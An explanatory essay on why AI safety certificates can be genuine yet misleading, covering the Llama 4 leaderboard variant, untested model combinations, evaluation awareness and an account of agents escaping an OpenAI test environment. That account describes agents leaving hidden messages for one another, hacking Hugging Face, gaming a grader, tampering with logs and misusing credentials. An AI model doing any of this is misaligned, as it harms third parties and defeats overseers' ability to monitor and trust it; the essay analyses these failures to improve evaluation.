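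This level of assurance does not exist yet. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-4 infeasible today and AAL-3 very difficult at best. They add that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high, because sophisticated deception could still defeat it.

Even perfect proof that a rival's public model was the one tested would not rule out a more dangerous model in another data centre. An agreement would therefore need checks on the rival's total compute as well as proof that the public and tested versions match.

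## How can a system hold a valid certificate and still be unevaluated or unsafe?

An AI system can have a genuine, correctly signed certificate and still be untested or dangerous. In a well-known case from April 2025, a developer disclosed that it had submitted a special version of its model for ranking, but many readers missed the disclosure.

### The ranked version of Llama 4 Maverick

LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model. The scores measure what people like, not safety, but customers use them much as they would a certificate.

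Meta released the weights of its model Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena and attributed it to "an experimental chat version". That score ranked Maverick second. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), it fell to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style, such as the length and formatting of answers. The version that people could download ranked 32nd on 12 April. Models' scores are often close, so the drop of 30 places may exaggerate the difference in quality.

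LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and changed its own policies. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) notes that Meta had not explicitly broken the site's rules.

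Meta also denied a rumour that it had trained the models on test questions, and it blamed their uneven quality on hosting services that were still setting them up. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

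If Meta had published a hash of the ranked weights next to the score, anyone could have compared it with the hash of the downloadable file. But this would have helped only readers who checked. The ranked model's full name already contained the word "Experimental", and the independent researcher Simon Willison told The Verge he was kicking himself for not reading the small print. A leaderboard can better protect readers who don't check by listing only versions they can use.

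Even then, a company could test many versions and release the one that scored highest by chance. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. The site let some companies do this without publishing every score. If all 27 variants were equally good and chance moved each score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest-scoring one would still score about 20 points above the average.

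Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every submitted score permanently and to limit private testing to, for example, three variants at a time. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on the leaderboard. Their proposals would make selective reporting on the site harder, but a company could still run similar comparisons in private and submit only the best variant.

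### One report for many systems

A company can also use one evaluation report to support claims about systems that the report does not cover, such as a sibling model or the same model on another host.

Suppose a laboratory has three sibling models, supports ten languages and four sets of tools, and sells access through five hosts. That makes 3 × 10 × 4 × 5 = 600 combinations. If the laboratory tested one model in English, without tools, on its own servers, it has direct evidence about only one combination. Languages alone can leave a wide gap. For example, Meta trained the Llama 4 models on text in 200 languages.

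Instead of running 600 full evaluations, the laboratory could test its standard set-up and then change one feature at a time, which would take only 19 tests. But this could miss dangers that arise from a combination of features. For example, a filter might catch requests for help with a cyberattack in English but not in Portuguese, and the model might be able to carry out the attack only with tools. The model would then pass the tests in Portuguese without tools and in English with tools, and only a test in Portuguese with tools would reveal the danger.

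A certificate can prevent some of this confusion by listing the models, languages, tools and hosts that the testers covered. Customers would then know that everything else was untested. The list wouldn't stop a salesperson from quoting only the overall result, and it doesn't settle how similar two models must be to share a report.

The EU's Code of Practice waives its requirement for outside evaluation if a model is "already proven comparably safe", according to a comparison of company practices by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The exemption saves effort when two models are nearly identical. But if the models are wrongly judged comparable, it also removes the outside evaluation most likely to expose the mistake.

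### Models that never reach the public

A scheme that starts at public release misses models that a company uses only internally. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running commands and using tools) escaped OpenAI's test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible.

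The table gives the main events. The 27 June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the other dates come from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents in a shared software store |
| Late May | An internal team notices such messages and unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
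| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security investigation; it later rebuilds the store and resumes evaluations |
| 11–12 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers and obtain credentials |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects further activity, connects it to the attack and discloses its role |

OpenAI ran the evaluation with weaker safeguards than its public service has, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, a certificate for the public service could have accurately described a protection that the internal system lacked.

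GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, to a lesser extent. METR had tested its final checkpoint, but tests of the model alone are weak evidence about what many copies will do together under reduced safeguards.

An earlier evaluation might have prevented the attack. If OpenAI had required every new model to pass a safety review before internal use, with further reviews during training, a reviewer might have learned of the messages that the internal team noticed in late May. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant those messages were. The review could also have required better isolation and monitoring before the cybersecurity tests began. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

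But there is good reason to doubt that testing the model earlier would have been enough. Unauthorised communication became more common as training went on, so an early snapshot might have passed. The agents also shared discoveries, which a test of a single agent would not have shown. Staff saw the 27 June alert and decided not to stop, and they might have responded the same way to another evaluation report. The attack took place during an evaluation, so running the same evaluation earlier in the same environment could simply have created the danger sooner.

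Checking the test environment before running dangerous tests in it would therefore have been the more useful safeguard. Companies could also register internal models and report serious incidents, including those before release. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the worst investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing before release.

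Outside evaluations often come too late to inform decisions about internal use. The Future of Life Institute records that outsiders finished testing GPT-5 only after OpenAI had deployed it widely inside the company. xAI, by contrast, said in a survey that outsiders finished testing Grok 4 before broad internal use, and that the last version they tested was the one it released. xAI did not name the evaluators, so these claims are hard to confirm.

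A company could still leave a model off the register. Regulators could look for undeclared training runs in its compute accounts, but they might miss small models or a run the company split to stay below a threshold.

### When the tested product behaves differently in use

Meta released a different model from the one it ranked, whereas Volkswagen sold the same diesel cars that passed official emissions tests. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* describes software in those cars that detected official tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

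Every car sold in the United States needed a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A hash of the engine software would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud, because the same software ran in the laboratory and on the road. Regulators investigated further only after researchers at West Virginia University, working with a non-governmental organisation, raised questions about the cars' emissions. The EPA then added screening for software designed to cheat emissions tests to its oversight, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

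An AI model can cause a similar problem without anyone programming it to cheat. It may be able to recognise when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. If it behaves better in the tests it recognises than in ordinary use, its safety results are misleading.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident reasoned openly about how to satisfy the test's grading program. In the evaluation, ExploitGym, models must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Some agents read its published code and concluded that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended method. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but some kept attacking Hugging Face for days to pass this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

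Hard tasks seem to have made unauthorised cooperation between the agents much more likely. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) before the incident, yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The main worry for a safety certificate is that a model may behave more safely because it has recognised a test, and these figures do not measure how often that happens.

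A simple calculation shows how large that effect could be. Let *a* be the share of test prompts that a model recognises as a test, *s* its refusal rate on those prompts, and *u* its refusal rate on the rest. The measured refusal rate is

*R* = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

Suppose a model refuses 970 of 1,000 harmful requests in its safety evaluation. If it recognises 80% of them as a test and refuses 99% of those, it must have refused only 89% of the others. If real users then send 1,000 similar requests and the model suspects a test in just 5% of cases, at the same refusal rates it would refuse about 895. Users would get about 105 harmful answers instead of the 30 expected from the certified result, even though the tested and deployed files are identical.

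Testers can look for this effect by changing details that might reveal a test. The UK's AI Security Institute examined an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for evaluation awareness and varied key features of the test environment to see whether they mattered. Testers can also build prompts from real conversations, and developers can monitor the model after release. These methods can still miss a model that recognises tests from details nobody thought to change. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

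### A genuine signature on a false result

An evaluator can sign a false result in good faith. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym checked only the answer, so an agent that looked the answer up could earn the same score as one that solved the task. If an evaluator had signed those scores without reading the transcripts, the certificate would have overstated the skills the model had shown.

AI agents can also interfere with the evidence that evaluators use. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent several days trying to trick the scorer into accepting the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

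The keys that authenticate records may also be at risk. Axios reports that agents gained access to 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. Another internal model used leftover signing-key material to create a new administrator credential. Neither incident involved forged safety certificates, but both show why evaluators should keep signing keys and original logs on machines that the tested model cannot reach.

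Attackers can exploit people's trust in a familiar source. Cesarano and Monperrus cite the discovery in February 2024 of roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any computer that loaded them. Signing those files would not have made them safe. A dishonest evaluator, perhaps one who depends on the developer for income, can also sign a result they know is false.

An independent co-signer makes errors and fraud more likely to be caught. Suppose a developer and an outside evaluator each have a 5% chance of approving a false result. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve it only 0.25% of the time. But if the evaluator copies the score from the developer's log, a corrupted log will mislead both. The evaluator therefore needs to run some of the tests or inspect the original evidence directly.

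The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how limited access can restrict an outside review. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warning signs in May and June fell outside that period. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days and that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can take these limits into account because the investigators disclosed them.

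A developer may also control what outside evaluators can publish. For GPT-5, evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish findings from before the release, and OpenAI had the final say over which of their findings appeared in the system card. A co-signature on the card would have been more informative if the evaluators had been free to publish their objections.

A public log prevents later changes to a result, and it can also expose selective reporting if evaluators must register each test before it starts. If a company registered 27 variants and published one score, anyone could see that 26 results were missing. The company could still hide results by testing variants without registering them, so an independent evaluator should control access to the official test.

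Neither co-signers nor logs can make a bad test informative. Two honest organisations could correctly record that a model refused all 1,000 harmful requests in a test, even if the requests were so crude that almost any model would have refused them. Other experts need to examine the requests and try harder ones to find out whether the test was too easy.

### Is a weak certificate worse than none?

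The strongest objection to weak certificates is that they can make people take more risks. Suppose a hospital is unsure whether an AI system is safe, so it lets the system handle only 100 cases a month unsupervised. The system then passes some superficial tests and receives a certificate. Passing lowers the chance that it has a serious fault from 10% to 8%, but the hospital now lets it handle 200 cases a month unsupervised. If expected harm is proportional to the chance of a fault times the number of cases, it rises from 10 to 16 units. The certificate would have reduced expected harm only if the hospital had increased unsupervised use by less than 25%.

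The Llama 4 ranking created some false confidence of this kind. Willison said Maverick's second place had really impressed him, but he later called the score "completely worthless" to him because he could not use the model that had earned it. No one has shown that the ranking led to unsafe use, and LMArena never offered it as a safety certificate. But developers who chose Maverick for its rank would have received a different model from the one they expected.

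Defenders of weak certificates can reply that even a weak certificate creates records and legal responsibility. Volkswagen's certificates failed to stop the pollution, but they gave regulators a definite claim to compare with the cars' real emissions. Without that claim, it would have been harder to show that Volkswagen had misled anyone. The company broke the law by selling cars that emitted more than the certified levels. In January 2017, it agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

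This case also shows how slowly liability can work. The affected cars date back to the 2009 model year, but the EPA issued its first notice of violation in September 2015, after people had been breathing the extra pollution for years. The penalties also depended on a law that required certificates and banned the cheating software. In the Llama 4 case, Meta had not broken any explicit LMArena rule, so the site published evidence and tightened its policy.

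On balance, a weak certificate is worth having if it contains a narrow claim that others can check and the issuer faces a penalty for making it falsely. Even if the test was poor, a critic can check a claim such as "This snapshot refused 970 of these 1,000 requests on 4 March" by repeating the test, and can explain what the test missed. A "safety-certified AI" badge gives a critic almost nothing to test and encourages a hospital to relax its own checks. Without the badge, the hospital would at least know it still had to do its own testing.
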